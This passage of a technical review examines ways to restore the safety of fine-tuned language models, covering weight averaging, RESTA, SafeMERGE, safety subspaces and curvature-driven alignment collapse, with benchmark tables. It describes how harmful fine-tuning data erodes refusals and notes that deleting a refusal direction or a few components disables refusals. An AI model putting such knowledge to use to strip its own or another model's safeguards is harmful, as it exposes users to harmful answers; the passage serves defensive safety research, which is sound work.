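| Original plus the projected part | 98 | 81.88 | 68.52 |

The projected part produced the whole improvement in refusals and none of the damage to general abilities. DARE, which randomly drops entries of the change and rescales the rest, raised the IFEval score only to 45.87%. Adding a smaller multiple of the full change would be another useful comparison, because it might also have kept the refusals while doing less damage.

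A provider can prepare LSSF's correction once and use it for every customer of the same aligned model, but the correction therefore doesn't account for how far each customer's training has moved the weights. If one job has moved a layer by 1 in the unsafe direction and another has moved it by 4, a fixed correction of 2 overshoots in the first model and leaves half the drift in the second. *TRACE* raises this concern about fixed-strength repairs in general. The provider could adjust α or η for each job, but would have to test every repaired model to find the right setting.

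## Repairing by merging with a safer model

Merging combines the fine-tuned weights with those of a safer model, usually by a weighted average. Projection can only weaken or remove parts of a customer's update, but merging can also add changes that make the model refuse more often. LSSF combines elements of both methods by adding a projected safety correction.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless model, because weights at the same position in a matrix have different functions in each network. Merging a fine-tuned model with a safer one can work because both started from the same weights. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) cites earlier findings that the average of two networks can stay accurate when they share part of their training.

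### Averaging with the aligned model

The simplest safer partner is the aligned model from which fine-tuning began. Give the fine-tuned weights a share λ, between 0 and 1, and the aligned weights the rest:

λ(W + ΔW) + (1 − λ)W = W + λΔW.

Averaging the weights of the aligned model and the customer's fine-tuned model gives the aligned model plus the customer's update multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1. This shrinks the update without changing its direction and adds nothing else to the model. With a LoRA adapter, the provider only has to multiply the matrix B by λ.

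Scaling shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the update by the same factor, but task performance and safety can change at different rates. Suppose both losses are quadratic along the line between the two models, with the task loss lowest at the fine-tuned model and the safety loss lowest at the aligned model. The merged model then keeps 1 − (1 − λ)² of the task improvement and λ² of the damage to safety.

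| Share of the update kept (λ) | Task improvement kept | Safety damage left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Cutting off the last part of the update can be worthwhile because that part adds little to the task and does much of the damage. Averaging does this without requiring the provider to know which direction is unsafe, but projection can do better if the provider does know. In the two-parameter example, where the safety rule was x₂ = 0, halving the free solution gives (0.5, 0.5), which keeps 75% of the improvement but still breaks the rule. Projection kept 80% and satisfied the rule.

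Refusals may change more abruptly than a quadratic function would, as they do at the edge of a safety basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) contrasts this abrupt change with the gradual decline typical of other abilities. If a model stopped refusing once it had moved 60% of the way along its update, λ = 0.5 would restore its refusals and λ = 0.7 would restore almost none. The provider has to test different values of λ to find the edge.

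Theory gives little help in locating it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 disturbed its weights. The paper derives from this a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning, which falls as the update gets longer. A shorter update has a better guarantee, but the guarantee covers only tiny updates. From that average alone, the best possible limit is

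Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖ΔW‖/0.003),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the whole update. The limit drops to 0.5 at a length of about 0.004. If fine-tuning changed each of 7 billion weights by only 0.0001, the length would be about 8.

### Tests of simple averaging

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested averaging on three models and four tasks. They wanted to preserve safety without additional safety data, and chose λ by performance on the task's validation data. They report that the merged models kept the safety of the aligned models while performing better on the tasks.

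Choosing λ this way repairs the model only if a partial update does at least as well on the validation data as the full update. That can happen when the customer's training has begun to fit peculiarities of the training examples. If performance keeps rising up to λ = 1, the provider ends up with the unrepaired model unless it excludes that value.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this merge on four chat models and two tasks, as a comparison for its own method. The results imply that, on average across the eight combinations, the merge kept 71% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and 17% of the increase in harmful answers. Those figures are near the 75% and 25% that the quadratic example gives for half the update. The share of the accuracy gain that was kept ranged from 50% to 93% across the combinations.

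It is unclear how much of the fine-tuning update they kept. They write the merge as the fine-tuned weights plus 0.5 times the instruct model's weights, which equals 1.5W + ΔW, where W is the instruct model's weights and ΔW is the update. Taken literally, this makes all the original weights 50% larger and would probably break the model. Dividing by 1.5 would keep two-thirds of the update (W + ⅔ΔW), while an ordinary equal average would keep half (W + ½ΔW).

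Averaging with the aligned model can't make the fine-tuned model safer than the aligned model itself, which is what the provider gets at λ = 0. Djuhera and colleagues point out that some instruct models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not very safe. Merging with a less safe model reduces safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruct models with their own base models, and the instruct models' safety scores on ToxiGen fell towards the base models' level.

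### RESTA: adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". Task arithmetic treats the weight change from one round of training as a vector that can be added to another model or subtracted from it. They assume that a customer's update combines a useful change with a step away from safety:

ΔW = ΔW_task − μS,

where S is a safety vector and μ is the size of the unwanted step. Adding γS to the fine-tuned model gives

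W + ΔW_task − (μ − γ)S.

The repair is exact if γ = μ, but nobody knows μ. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

To compute the safety vector S, they made a deliberately unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat and subtracted its weights from the aligned model's. They did not use the alignment difference as S because it reflects training for helpfulness as well as safety. To get training data for the unsafe copy, they fine-tuned the chat model on Alpaca and asked it the 550 harmful questions in CATQA, a test set they had written. They then took 100 questions that this fine-tuned model had answered unsafely and trained the aligned model on those questions and answers to make the unsafe copy. LSSF builds its safety vector by the same subtraction.

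RESTA removed much of the harm from models fine-tuned on programming, on mathematics, or on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. The table gives the average percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

| Test questions | Aligned model | LoRA | LoRA with RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 22.16 | 4.68 |
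| HarmfulQA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 | 10.60 | 1.54 |

HarmfulQA is a better test than CATQA because the safety vector was made using CATQA's questions. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, the vector also reduced unsafe answers after full fine-tuning from 45.46% to 24.09%, still more than double the aligned model's 10.20%.

The repair reduced task performance only slightly in these experiments. Scores fell by an average of 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 26.38% with LoRA, and the largest loss, on a programming test, was two problems out of 164.

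Other papers vary what is added to the fine-tuned model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merges an alignment vector into Llama-3 models specialised in medicine and finance, and reports large safety improvements with little or no loss on tests of those subjects. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a much smaller addition: only the aligned model's refusal direction is put back into the fine-tuned weights. Earlier work showed that deleting this direction from a model's weights stops it from refusing.

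### SafeMERGE: a safe adapter for selected layers

RESTA and simple averaging change every layer that the customer trained. SafeMERGE changes only those that seem to have drifted, and it uses a partner trained specifically to refuse:

1. Train a second LoRA adapter for the aligned model on harmful requests with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from a public collection, trained for ten passes each time, and kept the safest version.
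2. Apply Safe LoRA's cosine test to each layer of the customer's adapter.
3. Where the cosine is below the threshold τ, replace the customer's update ΔW_f with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s, where ΔW_s is the safe adapter's update. Leave the other layers alone.

Suppose the customer's training has moved a layer by 4 in an unsafe direction and the safe adapter moves it by 6 the other way. With α = 0.8, merging the two leaves an unsafe shift of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. Averaging with the aligned model at the same α would leave 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

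SafeMERGE also avoids the shrinkage that Safe LoRA's matrix C can cause, because it uses C only to compute the cosine and keeps most of the customer's update even in the layers it changes. The best settings were α of 0.7 or 0.8 and τ between 0.65 and 0.75. With these settings, SafeMERGE merged 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models.

The formula adds the products BA of the two adapters, so two rank-8 adapters can give an update of rank 16. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately would keep the rank at 8 but give a different update. For example, if B and A are the numbers 2 and 1 in one adapter and 1 and 2 in the other, both products are 2, and so is their average, but the averaged factors multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

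### The comparison across four models and two tasks

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured safety with DirectHarm, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Each cell shows task accuracy followed by the harmful score, both in per cent. "Mixed data" means they added 2,500 safety examples to the customer's dataset before training.

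| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Mixed data | RESTA | Merged with instruct model | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.67 / 5.0 | 27.37 / 27.8 | 26.00 / 7.5 | 24.94 / 7.5 | 25.90 / 9.5 | 26.15 / 10.2 | 26.96 / 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.20 / 5.0 | 72.60 / 12.5 | 71.20 / 12.2 | 57.10 / 5.8 | 64.50 / 8.1 | 71.40 / 10.7 | 72.20 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.80 / 11.3 | 78.24 / 28.3 | 77.40 / 12.5 | 74.20 / 11.9 | 77.10 / 13.5 | 77.90 / 15.1 | 78.50 / 8.8 |
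| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.40 / 11.3 | 78.80 / 23.5 | 78.50 / 11.8 | 75.70 / 10.3 | 77.40 / 14.2 | 78.30 / 16.7 | 79.00 / 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.38 / 18.2 | 70.13 / 25.3 | 72.69 / 13.7 | 60.73 / 18.8 | 69.30 / 17.4 | 74.37 / 22.3 | 72.90 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 73.60 / 18.2 | 79.60 / 26.0 | 80.00 / 12.5 | 75.80 / 18.5 | 78.50 / 17.6 | 82.80 / 19.5 | 80.30 / 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.60 / 14.2 | 77.00 / 22.1 | 77.80 / 12.5 | 56.30 / 18.3 | 65.70 / 17.7 | 78.10 / 19.4 | 78.40 / 10.1 |
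| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 73.20 / 14.2 | 78.80 / 20.2 | 79.20 / 13.1 | 74.20 / 15.7 | 77.60 / 14.9 | 79.10 / 17.1 | 79.50 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE preserved nearly all of the accuracy gain in all eight cases and had the lowest harmful score, alone or tied, in seven of them. On Llama-3.1 with GSM8K, it cut the harmful score from 28.3% to 8.8%, compared with 15.1% for Safe LoRA. Accuracy rose from 78.24% to 78.50%, a gain of only about three correct answers out of 1,319. Scores on HEx-PHI were similar, except that RESTA was slightly safer on both Llama-2 tasks.

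RESTA lost most of what the models had learned, keeping 48% of the accuracy gain on GSM8K with Llama-2 and between 8% and 37% in the other seven cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found far better results, but the two tests used different safety vectors. Djuhera and colleagues could not get the original harmful data, so they trained their unsafe models on AdvBench and HarmfulQA instead. If that training moved the weights further than training on 100 examples had, subtracting half of the change would also have disturbed the customer's model more.

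Djuhera and colleagues tuned their settings on the same safety tests they report. To check for overfitting, they repeated the search for τ with Llama-3.1 and GSM8K on 20% of the data. They got about 0.7 again, and similar scores on the remaining 80%. SafeMERGE also worked on three telecommunications datasets with a single value of α. On one of these, fine-tuning had raised Llama-2's harmful score from 5.0% to 36.7%. SafeMERGE reduced it to 6.9%, while accuracy fell from 38.7% to 38.5%.

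### How much comes from the safety data

Safe LoRA uses no safety examples, so its scores are not directly comparable with SafeMERGE's. On Llama-3.1 with GSM8K, the aligned model had a harmful score of 11.3%. A method that only removes parts of the customer's update has no obvious way to score lower than that. The best safe adapter scored 6.3% on its own. SafeMERGE scored 6.3 points lower than Safe LoRA, and the 2.5 points of that gap that lie below the aligned model's score probably reflect the extra safety training.

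Mixing safety examples into the customer's data is a fairer comparison, because it draws on the same collection of examples as SafeMERGE. SafeMERGE was more accurate in all eight cases, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and at least as safe. The comparison is still uneven, because the safe adapter was trained for ten passes over its examples, while the mixed-in examples got only as many passes as the customer's data, six for GSM8K and two for PubMedQA. This may be why mixing barely helped Llama-2 on PubMedQA.

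A provider with safety data could also briefly train the fine-tuned model on it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones, and that Llama-3.1's scores on three general tests went up slightly. Djuhera and colleagues do not compare merging with this option, so their results do not show whether merging has any advantage over brief retraining.

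Their evidence for choosing layers by cosine is also hard to interpret. When they chose layers by the size of the change instead, Llama-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1%. The aligned model scored 73.8% without fine-tuning, so a poor choice of layers seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a more useful control.

The safe adapter can also interfere with the customer's skill. Before merging the two adapters, *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) removes the components of its safety adapter that interfere with the customer's. In its tests, general-purpose merging methods sometimes gave slightly lower harmful scores but lost more task accuracy. The customer adapters in these tests contained little harm before merging, because a separate defence had protected them during training.

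The SafeMERGE experiments did not test deliberate attacks. The customers' data contained no planted harmful examples, and the test requests were not disguised to get past refusals. An attacker's update could be harder to repair, since SafeMERGE keeps 70% or 80% of it in the merged layers and all of it in the others. The experiments also did not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, though such refusals are a risk when the partner model was trained only on safe answers to harmful requests.

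### An outside test on a medical model

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared three merging methods on a Llama-3.2-3B model they had fine-tuned on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. They tuned the strength of each repair separately. Task arithmetic here means adding to the fine-tuned model a fraction of the difference between the original chat model and a version with further preference training.

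| Model | HarmBench refusals (%) | AdvBench refusals (%) | Medical exam accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

SafeMERGE again did best overall, but it recovered only about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. RESTA lowered both AdvBench refusals and accuracy. The exam is a weak measure of what the customer gained, because fine-tuning on the conversations had already lowered the score.

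The strength of the merge mattered as much as the method. The task arithmetic result in the table comes from adding 20% of the safety vector. When Seth and colleagues added all of it, the model refused only 13.5% of harmful requests, and its exam accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

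## Whether safety occupies directions of its own

Averaging with the aligned model shrinks every part of an update equally. Nearly all the other methods described so far target certain directions, on the assumption that these matter more for safety than for other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They found no linear subspace, in weights or in activations, that carried safety without also carrying general abilities. They conclude that filtering updates by subspace is fundamentally limited, because a filter that suppresses harm also suppresses useful learning.

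This conclusion is about subspaces that affect only safety. A provider could also use a subspace that affects safety more than the task, because removing the part of an update that lies in it would restore safety more than it reduced task performance.

### Keeping the inside or the outside

The methods take their directions from different places and treat them in opposite ways.

| Method | Source of the directions | Treatment of changes along them |
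|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, CSULoRA | Alignment difference V | Keeps them |
| AsFT | Alignment difference V | Leaves them free of penalty |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful prompts | Removes them |
| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Removes them |
| WSR-Tune | Layer inputs on harmful prompts with refusals | Freezes the most safety-sensitive coefficients |

Safety training changes a layer's outputs on harmful prompts, so the strong output directions of V probably overlap with the main output directions on those prompts. Safe LoRA would therefore keep an update along a shared direction, while SaLoRA would remove it.

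Keeping the inside of the alignment subspace has a weakness that follows from the algebra alone, because a projector ignores sign. Suppose safety training moved a layer's output by +2 along some direction. An update of +1 along it goes further the same way and an update of −2 undoes the safety training, but both lie inside the subspace and the projector keeps both. In the extreme case, an update of −V turns the aligned model back into the base model:

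W_aligned − V = W_base.

An exact projector onto V leaves this update unchanged, and AsFT's penalty on it is zero. Safe LoRA's faster matrix C does not detect it either. With V = diag(3, 1), the cosine between the update −V and its product with C is 0.96, well above any threshold that Hsu and colleagues used.

Real fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse V exactly. Ponkshe and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on whether harmful training does much of its damage inside the alignment subspace.

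### Projecting updates onto the alignment subspace

For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues took the k strongest output directions of V as the columns of U_k and formed the projector P_k = U_kU_kᵀ. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They replaced each update ΔW with P_kΔW, then measured the first copy's accuracy on GSM8K and the second copy's average harmfulness on AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini graded harmfulness from 1 to 5. One control used k of V's singular directions picked at random, and the other used the k strongest directions of a random matrix.

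The projection removed the same share of the harmful update as of the useful one. If changes inside the alignment subspace were safe, it should have removed more of the harmful update. The fraction of the update that remained, ‖P_kΔW‖²/‖ΔW‖², rose in proportion to k and was no higher than in the controls.

However, the surviving parts affected behaviour unequally. The table shows the results with half of the directions kept. Each cell gives the accuracy (%) of the copy trained on mathematics, then the harmfulness of the copy trained on harmful data.

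| Model | Aligned | Full update | Strongest half of V | Random half of V | Half from a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 / 2.80 | 36 / 4.07 | 25 / 3.51 | 23 / 3.37 | 22 / 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.41 | 26 / 2.61 | 25 / 2.09 | 25 / 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 61 / 2.09 | 55 / 1.92 | 53 / 1.78 | 53 / 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 / 1.47 | 72 / 2.16 | 65 / 1.81 | 64 / 1.62 | 64 / 1.66 |
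| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 2.12 | 76 / 1.66 | 74 / 1.53 | 75 / 1.48 |

V's strongest directions amplified the effects of both useful and harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model, regardless of the training data.

V may also be somewhat selective for harmfulness. In Llama-2, the strongest half of V kept 60% of the accuracy gain and 52% of the added harmfulness, compared with 50% and 25% for the random matrix. The gap is also larger for harmfulness than for accuracy in three of the other four models. This evidence is weak because the accuracies are rounded, the two scales are not comparable, and the results are somewhat noisy. For example, keeping 99% of the directions should almost reproduce the full update, but harmfulness in Llama-2 was 3.15 instead of 3.41.

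If the selectivity is real, harmful training does more damage inside the alignment subspace than elsewhere, which counts against Safe LoRA's reasoning. AsFT and CSULoRA share that reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test any of the three methods themselves. Safe LoRA could get its good results because its matrix C shrinks the LoRA update, even if the alignment subspace is no safer than any other.

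### Removing the alignment subspace

The second experiment reversed the projection. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mathematics dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then kept only (I − P_k)ΔW. They report that accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing V's strongest directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so random removal was the better choice.

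The published scores for this experiment are hard to interpret. Their captions describe the opposite projection, and the scores rise towards those of the fully fine-tuned model as k grows, as they should when the subspace is kept. If the subspace was kept, the strongest half of V in Llama-2 gave 25% accuracy and a harmfulness of 2.15, the same as the random matrix, so this experiment does not show the apparent selectivity of the first.

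None of the methods in the table above removes the alignment subspace, so the second experiment doesn't test any of them directly. It does suggest that reversing Safe LoRA, so that it removes the part of the update in that subspace instead of keeping it, would not fix the method.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked several other explanations. The pattern was the same when they replaced the developer's alignment with their own safety training, including a version using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model also failed to separate safety from learning. Two Qwen models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so the projections had not simply broken the models.

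### How much the updates overlap

V might just be the wrong place to look for a safety subspace. In a third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates with one another. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that held a chosen share of its squared size. With the directions of two updates as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, numbering k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

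overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 when every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, with k₁ and k₂ directions, have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. In three dimensions, for example, a floor and a wall each have two directions and share one, so their overlap is 0.5, below the 0.67 expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces with 400 directions each have an average overlap of about 0.10.

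Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The harmful update and the alignment difference, V, were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. A shared safety subspace should have made these two overlap strongly, because they change safety in opposite ways.

This result may only reflect how the updates were produced. Both of those updates came from short training runs that started from the same aligned model, whereas V came from a much longer process that started from the base model. Updates that share a starting point may use similar directions regardless of the training data.

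A more informative comparison uses safety-tuned models that the researchers made themselves by training the base models on safe answers from BeaverTails. The resulting safety update overlapped much more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one, even though the harmful examples also came from BeaverTails.

Still, two updates can overlap almost completely and differ in the direction that controls refusals. If they share 100 directions and each has one of its own, their overlap is 100/101, or 0.99. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusals in a given model, but they dispute that it belongs to a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

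### How much the activations overlap

The fourth experiment is most relevant to GuardSpace, SaLoRA and WSR-Tune, which take their directions from activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 each of mathematics problems, harmful BeaverTails prompts and ToxiGen prompts through the aligned model and two fine-tuned versions of it. They recorded each layer's activations for the last token the model generated. They computed the same overlap between the three sets and averaged it over the layers 65% to 90% of the way through the network.

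If harmful prompts had a region of their own, the two harmful sets should have overlapped more with each other than with mathematics. Sometimes they did, but in other cases a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics. Measuring earlier tokens led to the same conclusion, as did replacing the mathematics problems with ordinary harmless requests.

Harmful prompts can be distinguished from harmless ones by their activations even when the main directions of those activations overlap. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two harmless prompts produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate holds 99% of the squared size in both sets, so the overlap between their main directions is 1. Yet the second coordinate is positive for both harmful prompts and negative for both harmless ones. The linear probes used in developing SaLoRA could also distinguish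 harmful exchanges from ordinary ones.

For a null-space projector, though, the shared directions are what matter. The two harmful prompts in this example use both coordinates, so a projector that protected these prompts exactly would remove the entire update, and the adapter could learn nothing.

### Signs of partial separation

Other experiments suggest that safety is at least partly separable from usefulness. In the LSSF experiment, the projected part of a safety update raised refusals as much as the whole update did, but without the whole update's damage to general abilities. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that safety and usefulness always rise and fall together.

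*SafeSeek* (2026) reports a sparse set of components responsible for refusals. Removing these components from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% while largely preserving general abilities. This shows only that refusals need those components. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by changing other parts of the model, as Wei and colleagues suspected when freezing safety-critical neurons failed to protect their model.

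*Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that gradients from safety examples lie in few directions, and that a single refusal example nearly spans them. But the customer's task may need the same directions, so this finding doesn't show that safety has directions of its own.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that safety occupies separate directions, in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained LoRA adapters on harmful requests with safe answers and compared the adapters' main input directions with those of the original weights. The largest cosine between the two sets was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 after training all the weights. Adapters for finance and programming were less perpendicular to the original weights than the safety adapter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety adapter cut the attack success rate on one jailbreak test from 40.05% to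 7.80% and lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by one point.

This comparison used only the eight strongest directions of each weight matrix, but a model's abilities depend on many more. It also concerns safety that an adapter adds, not the refusals the developer had already trained into the model. Mou and colleagues' findings therefore support merging with a safety adapter, as SafeMERGE does, more than they support protecting a safety subspace during fine-tuning.

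Even an added safety update depends partly on shared directions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) removed the part of such an update that lay along the original weights' strongest directions. Safety scores fell, and the researchers had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate.

### Whether a null-space method needs a separate subspace

Defenders of GuardSpace can reply that it does not need a subspace exclusive to safety. It protects every direction that the sampled harmful prompts use, including those that also serve other purposes. The method requires only that the task use some directions outside the protected ones.

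If the task has no more main directions than the harmful prompts do, the overlap formula gives the average share of the task's directions that lies inside the harmful subspace. An overlap of 0.7 would leave 30% outside, and training could rely more on that part to compensate for what the projector blocks.

This reply answers the first three experiments, because GuardSpace does not use V or any other weight difference. The fourth still matters, because it found substantial overlap between harmful prompts and mathematics. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on three tasks, none of which resembled misuse, the model was more accurate on all of them with GuardSpace than with plain LoRA, so GuardSpace evidently left enough room to learn those tasks.

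The reply does not establish what the projector protects. It might preserve the model's usual responses to almost all prompts, including its refusals. GuardSpace would then still work on tasks that need only small changes to the model, but it would reduce performance more on tasks that require a broad change in behaviour.

There is some evidence for this in GuardSpace, where Zhang and colleagues got good results with a projector built from ORBench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Most of ORBench's prompts are harmless requests that sound harmful, but it also has a smaller toxic set, and the paper does not specify which they used. If they used the harmless ones, the projector's good results did not depend on harmful prompts.

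### What a change of coordinates can do

Kim and colleagues cite the evidence of entanglement but argue that safety is easier to protect after a suitable change of coordinates. Rotating the weight matrices into the directions that safety examples use most made the coefficients that WSR-Tune freezes more selective for safety. The share of the safety signal these coefficients covered, divided by their share of the GSM8K signal, rose from 1.12 to 1.48, where 1 means no selectivity. The ratio rose most, from 1.08 to 1.83, in the matrices that expand the signal inside each layer's feed-forward block.

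Rotating two subspaces together does not change the angles between them, so it cannot separate subspaces that overlap. Every overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues measured would be the same in the new coordinates. Kim and colleagues themselves say that their measurements do not imply complete separation.

Rotation changes which constraints a list of frozen coefficients can express. WSR-Tune can protect one set of input directions for one output and a different set for another. The projectors that Ponkshe and colleagues applied to weights treat every column of the update alike, so their experiments leave open whether this finer kind of constraint is more selective. The ratio of 1.48 is modest evidence that it is.

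The coordinate argument works better against a different criticism. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods find the same safety-critical weights when given different harmful prompts. They ran each method on ten datasets and scored its agreement as the number of components selected every time divided by the number selected at least once, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

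| What the method selects | Agreement across ten datasets | After removing components that also matter for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights (two scoring rules) | 0.28–0.72 | 0.15–0.37 |
| Neurons, as in SN-Tune | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. But the scores for weights and neurons are far above chance, since ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would share almost nothing. The lists seem to have a core in common, much of which is also used for ordinary instructions.

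Some of the disagreement between datasets could come from the choice of coordinates. If refusal depends on the sum of two weights, the first weight may be selected using one dataset and the second using another. After a suitable rotation, the sum becomes a single coefficient that can be selected using either dataset.

Kim and colleagues did not repeat the agreement test, but they did compute the rotation from one safety dataset and the importance scores from another. Jailbreak success was then 8.81%, compared with 6.90% when both came from the first dataset and 20.78% after ordinary fine-tuning. The protection therefore does not depend on using the same dataset for both, although the two setups may freeze different coefficients.

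### An experiment that would decide

No published comparison tests the opposing choices on the same update with matched controls. A researcher could fine-tune one aligned model on contaminated data and apply each candidate projector to the finished update: the inside and outside of V's strongest directions, the null space of harmful inputs, and SaLoRA's output directions. The comparison could also include WSR-Tune's constraint, as a projection that cancels changes to its frozen coefficients.

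Each candidate would need three controls. A random projector that removes the same fraction of the update would test whether the choice of directions matters. Scaling the whole update to the same final length would measure how much of the effect comes from shrinkage. The most informative control would be a projector built the same way, with the same number of directions, from ordinary harmless prompts. If it preserved refusals as well as the one built from harmful prompts, the protected directions would be general rather than specific to safety.

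The comparison should use harmful scores at equal task accuracy, because any projector can look safe by removing most of what the model learned. It would also need several random seeds and a task close to misuse, such as answering questions about poisons for a hospital, where harmful and legitimate inputs share the most directions. Repeating the runs with each constraint applied during training would show whether the model can still learn the task using the remaining directions.

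## Whether a constraint fixed at the start lasts through training

GuardSpace, SaLoRA, WSR-Tune and AsFT compute the directions to protect before fine-tuning starts and keep them fixed until it ends. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) takes the same approach with guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless. It computes a fixed safety subspace, mainly from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

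If the important directions change as the weights move, a fixed constraint could end up protecting the wrong ones. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training can curve into safety-sensitive directions even when it starts perpendicular to them. They add that null-space projection and gradient filtering do not prevent this, and cite GuardSpace as an example.

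### How curvature can bend training towards unsafe directions

Springer and colleagues measure safety by how probable the model makes the ideal answers to a set of prompts. Let Δθ be the change in all the weights, written as one long vector. Close to the aligned model, the loss of safety is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to a change in each direction. The d strongest directions of F form the sensitive subspace, and P_M is the projector onto it. (P_M keeps the dangerous part of an update, whereas GuardSpace's P removes it.)

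Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start of training and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first step almost avoids the sensitive subspace: ‖P_M g‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The path bends towards the sensitive subspace: ‖F^½ P_M Hg‖ ≥ γ.

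Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along it. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, gradient descent with very small steps gives

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

Almost all of the drift into the sensitive subspace comes from the second term, so the drift, weighted by sensitivity, grows as ½γt². The safety loss is half the square of this drift, or γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

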